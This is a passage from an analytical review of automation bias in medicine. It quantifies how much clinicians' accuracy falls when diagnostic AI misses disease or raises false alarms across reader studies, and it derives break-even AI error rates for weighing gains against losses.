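When the AI misses a lesion and marks the wrong place instead, it is sensible to put the case in the missed-disease group, because the patient is ill, and to count the reader as correct only if they find the lesion. Investigators can record separately whether the reader accepted the false mark. If there are enough such cases, they should form a separate group. In the older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, misplaced marks reduced readers' sensitivity about half as much as missing marks did.

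### Experienced readers and missed cancers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error in *Automation bias in action*, using the error-enriched set of 60 mammograms mentioned earlier. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted every case without AI and then, six weeks later, with commercial software from Lunit. The software put a prompt on any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Eye trackers recorded where the readers looked.

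The AI as displayed missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35 percent) and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 healthy cases (70 percent). These rates are high because the investigators chose the set to contain many errors.

| Cases | Measure | Median without AI | Median with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% | −32 points |
| 14 healthy cases the AI flagged | Specificity | 21% | 39% | +18 points |

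Without AI, the median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI missed; with it, between 5 and 6. On the 14 false alarms, the median reader correctly cleared 3 cases without AI and between 5 and 6 with it. If the medians are treated as averages, accuracy on all 28 AI-incorrect cases fell only from 46 to 39 percent, a pooled loss of 7 points that would have hidden the 32-point loss on cancers.

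All ten readers probably found fewer of these cancers with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. The investigators used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a smaller value with ten readers, and the exact version gives this value only if sensitivity changes in the same direction for all ten.

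However, the test doesn't account for variation among cancers. If the loss varied between cases and readers as much as in the earlier sample-size example, its standard error would be nearly 10 points. The average loss on other cancers that the AI misses could then plausibly be between about 11 and 53 points.

The eye-tracking data may explain part of the loss. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about 11 instead of 12 over a 25-second reading. Hall quotes the investigators' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The difference is small compared with the 32-point loss, so readers may also have taken missing prompts as reassurance, the other explanation that Alberdi and colleagues suggested. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to check whether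 the readers who missed each cancer had looked at it.

The absence of a prompt was also unusually misleading in this set. If the 14 missed cancers had no prompts at all, then 14 of the 20 mammograms without prompts showed cancer, whereas in routine screening almost no mammograms without prompts would.

### Why specificity rose

The median reader still recalled 61 percent of these healthy women, a specificity of 39 percent, although Hall writes that readers handled the false prompts well and maintained good specificity.

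Specificity also could not fall much further, because readers working alone had already recalled 79 percent of the same women. The AI and the readers evidently flagged the same healthy tissue. That explains why false alarms did little harm in this set, but not why readers did better with them than without them.

The AI round always came second, so practice may have helped. Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain the higher specificity and lower sensitivity that the study found. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern in another set with many cancers, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7 percent and raised specificity by 28 percent. The cases that the AI got right could be used to test this explanation, but only six of them were healthy.

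The scores on the prompts may have mattered too. AuntMinnie shows a healthy case on which the AI placed three prompts, two with a score of 35 percent and one with 10 percent. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers about tissue that worried them without AI, even though the output counted as a false alarm under the study's threshold.

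Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should prioritize reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms, but should do so without adding prompts. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. With an existing model, reducing misses conflicts with limiting prompts. Zeng and colleagues pooled results for a widely used mammography AI that gives each examination a score of up to 10. At a threshold of 9, the AI missed cancer in 0.12 percent of examinations and raised false alarms in 10.8 percent. At a threshold of 3, it missed cancer in 0.02 percent and raised false alarms in 71.8 percent. For every 1,000 examinations, lowering the threshold from 9 to 3 would therefore avoid about one miss and add about 610 false alarms.

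Even if readers dismiss many false alarms, the ones they accept can still raise the recall rate. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a radiologist gave a first opinion, and a second radiologist could overturn it. The odds that the second radiologist overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Yet when the investigators adjusted the results to a cancer rate of 0.6 percent, the recall rate was 20.8 percent with AI as first reader and 16.8 percent with a human. The AI had lower specificity than the human first readers (79.5 versus 84.5 percent), so it gave the second readers more false alarms to catch.

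### Converting the loss to practice

A 32-point loss on missed cancers lowers overall sensitivity by much less. The earlier formula for average accuracy also works for sensitivity if the share of cancers that the AI misses, *m*, replaces its error rate:

change in overall sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × gain on flagged cancers − *m* × loss on missed cancers

In the test set, *m* was 35 percent, so the 32-point loss would lower overall sensitivity by 11.2 points before any gain on the flagged cancers. In practice, *m* is usually much smaller. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* describes a study in which the AI missed 10.1 percent of cancers. If *m* is 10 percent, the same loss lowers overall sensitivity by about 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset it. These figures are approximate because the formula needs an average loss, and 32 points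 is a difference between medians.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The AI misses six of the cancers, and a reader using it finds about two fewer of those six than they would alone.

The miss rate should come from the same software, at the same threshold, and with the same definition of a miss as the 32-point loss. Hall reports in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that a version of Lunit's software missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers, or 14 percent. At that rate, the average loss across all cancers would be 4.5 points. But this study required a mark in the precise location, and radiologists who reviewed the missed cancers judged only 61.7 percent of them to be actionable. A software miss can't reduce detection of cancers that readers would never have found. If the 32-point loss applied only to the actionable cancers,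 the average loss would be 2.8 points.

The same calculation works for false alarms if it uses the share of healthy cases that the AI flags. The AI with the 10.1 percent miss rate had a specificity of 94.3 percent, so it would flag about 567 of the 9,940 healthy women in the example. If readers lost 20 points of specificity on those women, overall specificity would fall by 1.1 points, but about 113 more healthy women would be called back. Because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer, a small change in specificity can affect many more people than a larger change in sensitivity.

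### False results on chest X-rays

In the sham chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms and misses by the AI both reduced radiologists' accuracy. Six radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up CT scan, using 90 X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. They read the set once without AI and then three more times, at least a month apart, with what they believed were different AI programs. The investigators excluded one radiologist who didn't fully believe the cover story and analyzed the other five.

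The investigators showed the same sham results each time and varied only the presentation. They told radiologists that the AI results would be either saved or deleted, and in one session they added a box around any area the AI marked as abnormal.

| Condition | Radiologists' miss rate on the 4 cancers the AI missed | Radiologists' false-alarm rate on the 8 healthy cases the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
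| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When results were saved and no box was shown, the radiologists' sensitivity fell by 30.3 percentage points and their specificity by 34.6. These drops are similar in size, but the radiologists had been right on 97 percent of the cancer readings and only 49 percent of the healthy ones. They therefore had a net loss of about a third of their correct answers on the cancers and 71 percent on the healthy cases.

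The estimates are imprecise. Five radiologists reading four cancers give only 20 readings per condition, so a 30-point loss is about six readings. The confidence interval for the unaided false-alarm rate runs from 19 to 82 percent. Four AI misses are also fewer than the six needed for a statistically significant result on the exact test described earlier.

The radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes than in the matching session without them (p = 0.04), although the missed cancers had no box. The investigators suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists more attention for the images without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the difference.

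False alarms were more common when radiologists believed the results would be saved instead of deleted (86.0 versus 80.5 percent, p = 0.03). The investigators suggest that readers are less willing to disagree with an AI if the disagreement stays on record. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study similarly said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

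### A study of false alarms alone

The aneurysm study can't show whether false alarms or missed findings mislead readers more, because it included no scans where the AI missed an aneurysm. The AI raised at least one false alarm on ten of the 20 scans and made no errors on the other ten.

The study's results for false alarms depend on how the readers' answers are counted. The 40-point loss among inexperienced readers, described earlier, is a drop in how often they were certain that no aneurysm was present. Some of them moved only from "certainly not present" to "likely not present", which isn't a change of diagnosis. When the investigators counted only "likely present" or "certainly present" as a positive answer, these readers' specificity per patient across the whole set fell from 81 to 66 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

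The change in certainty still affected follow-up recommendations by inexperienced readers, who recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans on the false alarms with AI and 9 without it. Moderately and very experienced readers showed no significant change. Specificity for all nine readers together was 79 percent both with and without AI.

Many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, so they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. That attitude could make misses especially harmful, but the study could not test this.

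### Withholding wrong predictions

An AI might avoid both kinds of harm by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in their experiment on acute respiratory failure. They withheld 28 predictions from one group, including a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect selection method. Because the rest were wrong, unneeded treatments in the table below mostly reflect AI false alarms, and omitted treatments mostly reflect AI misses.

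| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The rates come from separate statistical models, so they don't combine exactly. For example, accuracy with predictions withheld was 55 percent, lower than the 59 and 58 percent that the two error rates imply.

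Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the harm from false alarms but none of the harm from misses. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, much as mammogram readers may be reassured by a missing prompt. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions for which the AI did show a prediction came to mind more easily. They note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so the 5-point recovery in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean patients would be better off.

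The result was weaker for diagnosis, the study's planned main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63 percent without AI, 53 percent with the predictions shown and 62 percent with them withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent when the AI withheld its predictions, but the increase was not statistically significant. The evidence that withholding leads to omissions therefore comes mainly from treatment decisions.

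### Which error misleads readers more

The table shows the losses in percentage points. For the chest X-rays, it uses the session with results saved and no box.

| Task | Loss when the AI missed disease | Loss when the AI raised a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 32 | −18 (readers improved) |
| Chest X-rays | 30 | 35 |
| Treating respiratory failure | 10 | 15 |
| Brain aneurysms | Not tested | 40 for inexperienced readers, 0 for very experienced |

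AI misses lowered sensitivity in all three studies that included them. False alarms had a less consistent effect. They did more harm than misses in two studies, though the differences were small and the estimates imprecise. In the mammography study, readers did better on false-alarm cases with AI than without it. These results don't establish that either kind of error is generally more misleading.

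*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* doesn't settle the question either. Readers followed 76 percent of the AI's false alarms, slightly more than the 70 percent of its misses described earlier. Their false-alarm rate when working alone was also lower than their miss rate (about 19 versus 46 percent), which suggests that the AI's false alarms changed more answers than its misses did. But both unaided rates cover all cases, not only those the AI got wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of false alarms that readers rejected, giving 23, 24 and 30 percent in different places.

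The mammography and chest X-ray studies may disagree partly because they presented the AI's results differently. The mammography software showed a score with each prompt, which gave readers a reason to discount low-scoring ones. In the chest X-ray study, the experimenter read each result aloud as "normal" or "abnormal". The mammography software also flagged 70 percent of the healthy mammograms, while the chest X-ray AI flagged 8 of the 45 healthy X-rays, so the mammogram readers had more reason to become skeptical.

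The choice of cases also affects the comparison. In the mammography study, readers working alone were right on 71 percent of the cancers the AI missed but only 21 percent of its false alarms, so wrong AI output could lower accuracy much further on the missed cancers. A fairer comparison would use healthy and diseased cases that a separate group of unaided readers had already got right equally often.

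## How large the losses are across specialties

The losses described so far range from none to 40 percentage points, and one group of readers did better on the AI's false alarms than they had without the AI. Studies in other specialties rarely report the loss directly. Some publish enough counts to calculate it, while others report figures that are easily mistaken for a loss.

### Losses calculated from published counts

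In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists marked fractures on 336 X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. They read the X-rays first alone and then, after eight weeks, with commercial software. The software was less accurate per examination than the radiologists (74.8 versus 83.4 percent), but their accuracy rose to 90.7 percent when they used it, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

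With the software, radiologists also found slightly fewer of the individual fractures, 77.1 percent instead of the 79.9 percent they found alone. The loss came from the 80 of 206 fractures that the software missed. Among these, the average radiologist dropped 16.3 that they had marked when working alone and added 6.7 new ones, a net loss of 9.6 fractures, or 12 percentage points. On the 126 fractures that the software marked, the average radiologist gained 3 percentage points.

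The investigators write that radiologists frequently overruled the software when it missed a fracture. They also report that the software disagreed with most of the radiologists 86 times, and that the majority was right in 76 of those. But the radiologists made these readings without the software's help, so the counts can't show that anyone overruled it.

Other counts do support the claim. At least five of the seven radiologists had found 52 of the 80 fractures the software missed when they read without AI, so the average radiologist must have found between 45 and 61. Dropping 16 of those is a loss of 27 to 37 percent. Some of that loss is probably ordinary inconsistency, since radiologists also dropped 7 to 8 percent of the fractures they had found when the software marked them.

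*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites medical texts. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and citations, and could then change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 readings. The published counts imply that physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before seeing its answer and 31 afterwards, a loss of 18 percentage points. In the other 644 readings, right answers rose from 473 to 577, a gain of 16 points.

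Physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but only 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. This difference suggests that persuasive errors do much more harm than unpersuasive ones, although the investigators didn't randomize the citations, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

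In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists classified 115 slides of throat tissue into four categories, from normal tissue to invasive cancer. They read the slides with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI missed 6 of the 39 cancers. In the 48 AI-aided readings of those six cancers, the pathologists missed the cancer 19 times.

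In 5 of those 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI. The net loss is therefore at most 5 of 48 readings, or 10 percentage points. It could be smaller, or even a gain, because the study doesn't report how many of the 29 correct aided readings had been wrong without AI. Pathologists were right without AI in at most 34 readings, so the 5 they then got wrong with AI make up at least 15 percent of their correct unaided readings.

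The AI had displayed low confidence on all six missed cancers. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists didn't take this into account, but five abandoned diagnoses are too few to compare levels of experience. The evidence on false alarms is also unclear, because the text describes three slides that the AI wrongly called cancer, all corrected by the pathologists, while the reported specificity implies six.

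The simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of the loss in accuracy. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis was right in about 14 of 47 consultations (30 percent) with the suggestions hidden and 6 of 51 (12 percent) with them visible. These figures assume that the study counted the physician and the AI as agreeing whenever both were right. The 18-point difference only approximates the loss, because the AI's suggestions depended on what happened in each consultation.

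### Figures that are not losses

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that highlights signs of autism in a child's medical records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, two with the software and two without. With the software, they were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5 percent) when it was right and 4 of 10 (40 percent) when it was wrong. Leroy and colleagues describe this difference as characteristic of automation bias.

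The software was wrong about only two children, and the study reports unaided accuracy for just one of them. Participants made the right decision about that child 3 out of 6 times without the software and 2 out of 6 times with it. The child's records also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, that revealed the diagnosis.

The study's other counts imply that clinicians made five unaided decisions about the second child, of which anywhere from none to all were correct. Across both children, the effect of wrong advice on accuracy could therefore have been anywhere from a 13-point gain to a 33-point loss. On the cases where the software was right, unaided accuracy must have been between 65 and 81 percent, which is higher than the 62.5 percent with the software. The 22.5-point gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice therefore doesn't show that correct suggestions helped or that wrong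 ones hurt.

Leroy and colleagues also found that trainees were never right when the software was wrong, but this result comes from four decisions. Participants could adjust how strictly the software identified signs of autism. This could change its suggestion, so some participants may not have ended up with a wrong one.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from a language model, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were 46 times as high as when the list included it (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 5,868).

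This ratio measures missed improvement as well as harm. A list that omits the right diagnosis is unlikely to help a physician find it, so the ratio could be large even if no physician abandoned a right answer. Showing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Physicians rated the model's information as less useful when the right diagnosis was missing, but they gave these ratings after learning the answer, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the error.

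Explanations might help clinicians detect errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| Output shown | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave that wrong diagnosis | Change in overall accuracy compared with no AI |
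|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | +12.2 points |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. The clearest finding is that radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis much more often when it headed a list. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize errors. All of these comparisons are imperfect because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format.

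The investigators could calculate a loss for each format because the group without AI read the same 20 cases, but the published results don't include that group's accuracy on the cases GPT-4 got wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

An AI can also give poor advice without lowering average performance. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every option without seeing the AI's advice.

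Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1 percent of decisions without AI and 56.3 percent when the AI recommended a single treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8 percent of the time, so many physicians evidently rejected or improved on poor advice.

When the recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a treatment one step away from it more often than unaided physicians did (38.8 versus 25.5 percent, p = 0.09). These treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. Physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. In another group, the AI listed treatments to avoid. When that advice was poor, physicians chose the listed treatments in 4.1 percent of decisions,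 compared with 15.5 percent without AI.

The published results don't give the share of optimal decisions separately for good and poor advice. The average could therefore hide a loss on cases with poor advice if there was a gain on cases with good advice.

### Trials of deliberately wrong language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial of planted errors that Sánchez describes, which took place in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and check its output, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

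Physicians who received AI recommendations containing errors on three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who received the errors got their first-choice diagnosis right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

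These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted differences on those would be twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger still, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

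The trial provides strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after training. But both groups had AI, so the difference between them combines the accuracy gained from correct advice with the accuracy lost to wrong advice, as in the breast imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main results from this section and earlier ones. A dash means no separate figure is available, and a negative loss means readers improved.

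| Specialty and study | Readers | AI-incorrect cases | Errors | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Loss (points) | Unaided comparison on the same cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | 10 | 14 | Real | 71% | 39% | 32 | Yes |
| Breast: Taib and colleagues, false alarms | 10 | 14 | Real | 21% | 39% | −18 | Yes |
| Breast: Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 20 aided, 19 unaided | Some of 20 | Real | 46% | 21% | 25 | Yes, other readers |
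| Breast: Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 | Fabricated | – | 20–46% | – | No |
| Breast: Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 | 15 | Fabricated | – | 62–67% | – | No |
| Chest: Bernstein and colleagues, missed cancers | 5 | 4 | Fabricated | 97% | 67% | 30 | Yes |
| Chest: Bernstein and colleagues, false alarms | 5 | 8 | Fabricated | 49% | 14% | 35 | Yes |
| Chest: Prinster and colleagues | 220 | 2 of 8 per reader | Fabricated | – | 25% | – | No |
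| Skeletal: osteogenesis imperfecta study, missed fractures | 7 | 80 fractures | Real | 56–76% | 44–64% | 12 | Yes |
| Vascular: aneurysm study, inexperienced | 3 | 10 | Real | 63% | 23% | 40 | Yes |
| Vascular: aneurysm study, very experienced | 3 | 10 | Real | 63% | 63% | 0 | Yes |
| Pathology: Guo and colleagues | 8 | 15 | Real | 28% | 22% | 7 | Yes |
| Pathology: Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, missed cancers | 8 | 6 | Real | At most 71% | 60% | At most 10 | Yes |
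| Endoscopy, electrocardiography, knee and spine: Cabitza and colleagues | Over 300 | About 20–30% of cases | Simulated AI in the spine task | – | – | – (readers gave up 14–18% of right answers) | Yes, first answers |
| Psychiatry: Leroy and colleagues | 21 | 2 | Real | 50% (one case) | 33% (same case) | 17 | For one case, other readers |
| Dermatology: Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 92 readings | Real | 52% | 34% | 18 | Yes |
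| Intensive care: Jabbour and colleagues | 259 | 28 predictions, about 90% wrong | Real | 62% | 50% | 12 | Yes |
| Intensive care: Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 | Some of 6 | Real | – | – | – | Yes, not reported separately |
| General diagnosis: Harada and colleagues | 22 | 8 | Real | 39% | 31% | 8 | Yes, other readers |
| General diagnosis: Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 | 98 consultations | Real | About 30% | About 12% | About 18 | Approximate |
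| General diagnosis, language model: trial of AI-trained physicians | 44 | 3 | Fabricated | – | – | – | No |
| Radiology, language model: Spitzer and colleagues | 101 | 4–7 of 20 | Real | – | – | – | Yes, not reported separately |
| Blood diseases, language model: Yu and colleagues | 28 | – | Real | – | – | – | Yes, not reported as accuracy |

### Differences that come from study design

The choice of cases can produce very different losses even when clinicians respond to wrong advice in the same way. Pathologists gave up 12 of 34 right answers when PulmoFoundation was wrong, and physicians gave up 17 of 48 when CORA was wrong. Both groups gave up 35 percent of their right answers, but accuracy fell by 7 points for the pathologists and 18 points for the physicians.

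Most of the difference comes from unaided accuracy, which was 28 percent on the cases PulmoFoundation got wrong and 52 percent on those CORA got wrong. The pathologists also corrected four of their own errors despite the wrong advice, while the physicians corrected none. Readers can lose even more accuracy when errors are fabricated on easy cases, such as the missed cancers in the chest X-ray experiment, because they would get more of those cases right unaided.

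Experiments with simulated AI can also make wrong advice more persuasive than usual. The Dratsch experiment probably did this by opening with ten correct suggestions, and the Prinster experiment probably did it by prefilling answers.

Studies with many trainees will often find larger losses. In the aneurysm study, wrong advice affected inexperienced readers more, and in the breast imaging experiment, early-stage residents had a larger gap in performance between right and wrong advice. The autism study has too few decisions to add much evidence.

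The size of the loss also depends on the answers available to readers. In a yes-or-no task, a reader who doubts the AI's conclusion has to accept or reject it. The sepsis physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from, so they could follow the advice partway. In practice, clinicians can often order another test or ask a colleague, so a study that forces an immediate diagnosis may overstate the harm.

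### Possible differences between specialties

Some of the variation could come from differences between the tasks. When readers search an image for something small, an AI that fails to mark it can affect where they look as well as how they interpret what they see. A pathologist classifying tissue already in view may be able to check the AI more easily. Advice about a rare disease may be harder to check than a mark on an X-ray, because the clinician has to know the disease.

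Clinicians' habits could also differ. The radiologists in the osteogenesis imperfecta study tended to mark too many fractures, perhaps, the investigators suggest, because of the consequences of missing one in these children. Software that marked fewer fractures therefore led them to drop many false alarms, but also some real fractures. Readers who already hesitated to mark fractures might have gained less.

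The table can't establish any of these explanations. In breast imaging alone, the same ten readers lost 32 points on missed cancers and gained 18 on false alarms, a wider spread than most of the differences between specialties. Both pathology studies found small losses or none, but the AI erred mostly on difficult slides, so these results don't show that pathologists are unusually good at resisting wrong advice.

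A fair comparison would use the same study design in each specialty, with clinicians of similar seniority and cases that unaided readers get right equally often. The six experiments by Cabitza and colleagues come closer than most because they all recorded readers' answers before and after the AI's advice, but the cases and readers differed between experiments.

### Why a single average would mislead

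An average across studies can hide opposite effects, as the pooled loss did within the study by Taib and colleagues. The average would be better without the Dratsch and Prinster experiments, because their gaps of 37 to 64 points include the gain from correct advice. Even then, it would depend on how many studies happened to use trainees, easy cases or AI that missed disease.

*AI Consilium* describes a pooled analysis by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians generally did better with language models than without them on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied widely. That average improvement doesn't show how much accuracy clinicians lose when the model is wrong. The pooled analysis by Cabitza and colleagues is more useful here because it yields the share of right answers that participants gave up, which was 14 to 18 percent. To convert that share into a loss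 of accuracy, a hospital would need to know how often its clinicians would be right without the AI on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Pooling can also count the same experiment twice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. This may be the dermatology experiment described earlier, which also had 223 participants.

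All the losses in the table come from studies that used archived images, written cases or simulated patients rather than routine care, and the clinicians knew they were being studied. Routine records usually contain only the final diagnosis, so they don't show whether the clinician would have been right without the AI. Hospitals could find out by having clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI output in a random sample of cases, then checking both that diagnosis and the final one against later tests or follow-up.

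## The AI error rate at which gains and losses balance

The break-even error rate is the AI error rate at which the losses from wrong advice cancel the gains from right advice. A hospital can compare this single figure with the error rate of the software it is considering.

The figure follows from the formula for the average change in accuracy, (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*. Setting this to zero and solving for *e* gives:

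break-even error rate = *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In the earlier example, where good advice raises accuracy by 5 points and bad advice lowers it by 30, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 35, or 14.3 percent.

The formula treats a lost correct reading and a gained one as equally important. If losing one costs *k* times as much as gaining one is worth, the loss counts *k* times:

break-even error rate = *g* ÷ (*g* + *k* × *l*)

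With *k* = 3, the break-even rate in the example falls from 14.3 to 5.3 percent. The choice of *k* can determine whether an AI passes, meaning that its error rate is below the break-even rate. PulmoFoundation was wrong on 2.3 percent of readings, and the dermatology model CORA on 12.5 percent. When gains and losses count equally (*k* = 1), both pass easily, with break-even rates of 57 percent for PulmoFoundation and 47 percent for CORA. With *k* = 10, those rates drop to 12 and 8 percent, and only PulmoFoundation would still pass.

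If the gain is positive and the measured loss is zero or negative, as the loss was for false alarms in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the AI helps at any error rate, so there is no break-even rate. If the gain is zero or negative and the loss is positive, the AI doesn't help at any error rate.

### Separate costs for misses and false alarms

A single *k* is too crude when a missed cancer and a needless recall have very different consequences. Investigators can instead measure the gain and the loss separately for diseased and healthy cases. They then need the prevalence of disease, the share of diseased cases the AI misses and the share of healthy cases it flags.

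In this invented example, 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. The AI misses 10 percent of the cancers and flags 6 percent of the healthy women.

| Group | Women | Effect of the AI on readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, AI flags it | 54 | +5 points | 2.7 more cancers found |
| Cancer, AI misses it | 6 | −30 points | 1.8 fewer cancers found |
| Healthy, AI clears her | 9,344 | +1 point | 93 fewer needless recalls |
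| Healthy, AI flags her | 596 | −20 points | 119 more needless recalls |

Overall, readers using the AI find 0.9 more cancers and recall 26 more healthy women. The gains and losses balance if finding one more cancer is worth about 29 needless recalls.

The break-even error rate is no longer a single number, because the acceptable miss rate depends on the false-alarm rate and on how many needless recalls finding one cancer justifies. If finding one cancer justifies 100 needless recalls, the AI in this example could miss up to 13 percent of cancers before it did more harm than good. If it justifies only 20, the limit is 8 percent, which this AI exceeds.

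Prevalence matters just as much. If half of the 10,000 women had cancer, as in many reader studies, the same effects would produce 75 more cancers found and only 13 more needless recalls. Adding up the gains and losses among such a study's own cases would therefore make the AI look better than it would be in screening.

### An AI that was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that was wrong often enough that the losses from its errors could offset the gains from its correct answers. It had performed well on its original test images, but it was wrong on 9 of 21 (43 percent) X-ray examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital.

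In an online survey, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each reviewed three randomly assigned examinations. For each image, they decided whether it showed an abnormality, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI and answered again. After the last image, they saw the AI's assessment of the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer.

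| Group | Gain | Loss | Break-even error rate | Break-even rate with *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% | 48% |
| Students | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 58% | 31% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 77% | 53% |

If lost and gained correct answers count equally, every break-even rate is above the AI's 43 percent error rate, which fits the finding that even this poor AI raised average accuracy. If a lost correct answer counts three times as much as a gained one, the AI does more harm than good for students.

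An AI that was wrong on 74 percent of examinations should not be expected to help, because readers would notice and would do better by choosing the opposite of its suggestions. By the end of the study, after only three examinations each, participants' trust in AI had fallen by 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

The gain and loss are also unreliable. Rainey and colleagues scored unaided answers for each image but final answers for each examination. A fracture may be visible in only one view, so a participant who rightly saw nothing in another view could be marked wrong. That would make unaided accuracy too low on abnormal examinations, which inflates the gain and shrinks the loss. On normal examinations the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because a mistaken suspicion on one image makes the answer for the whole examination wrong.

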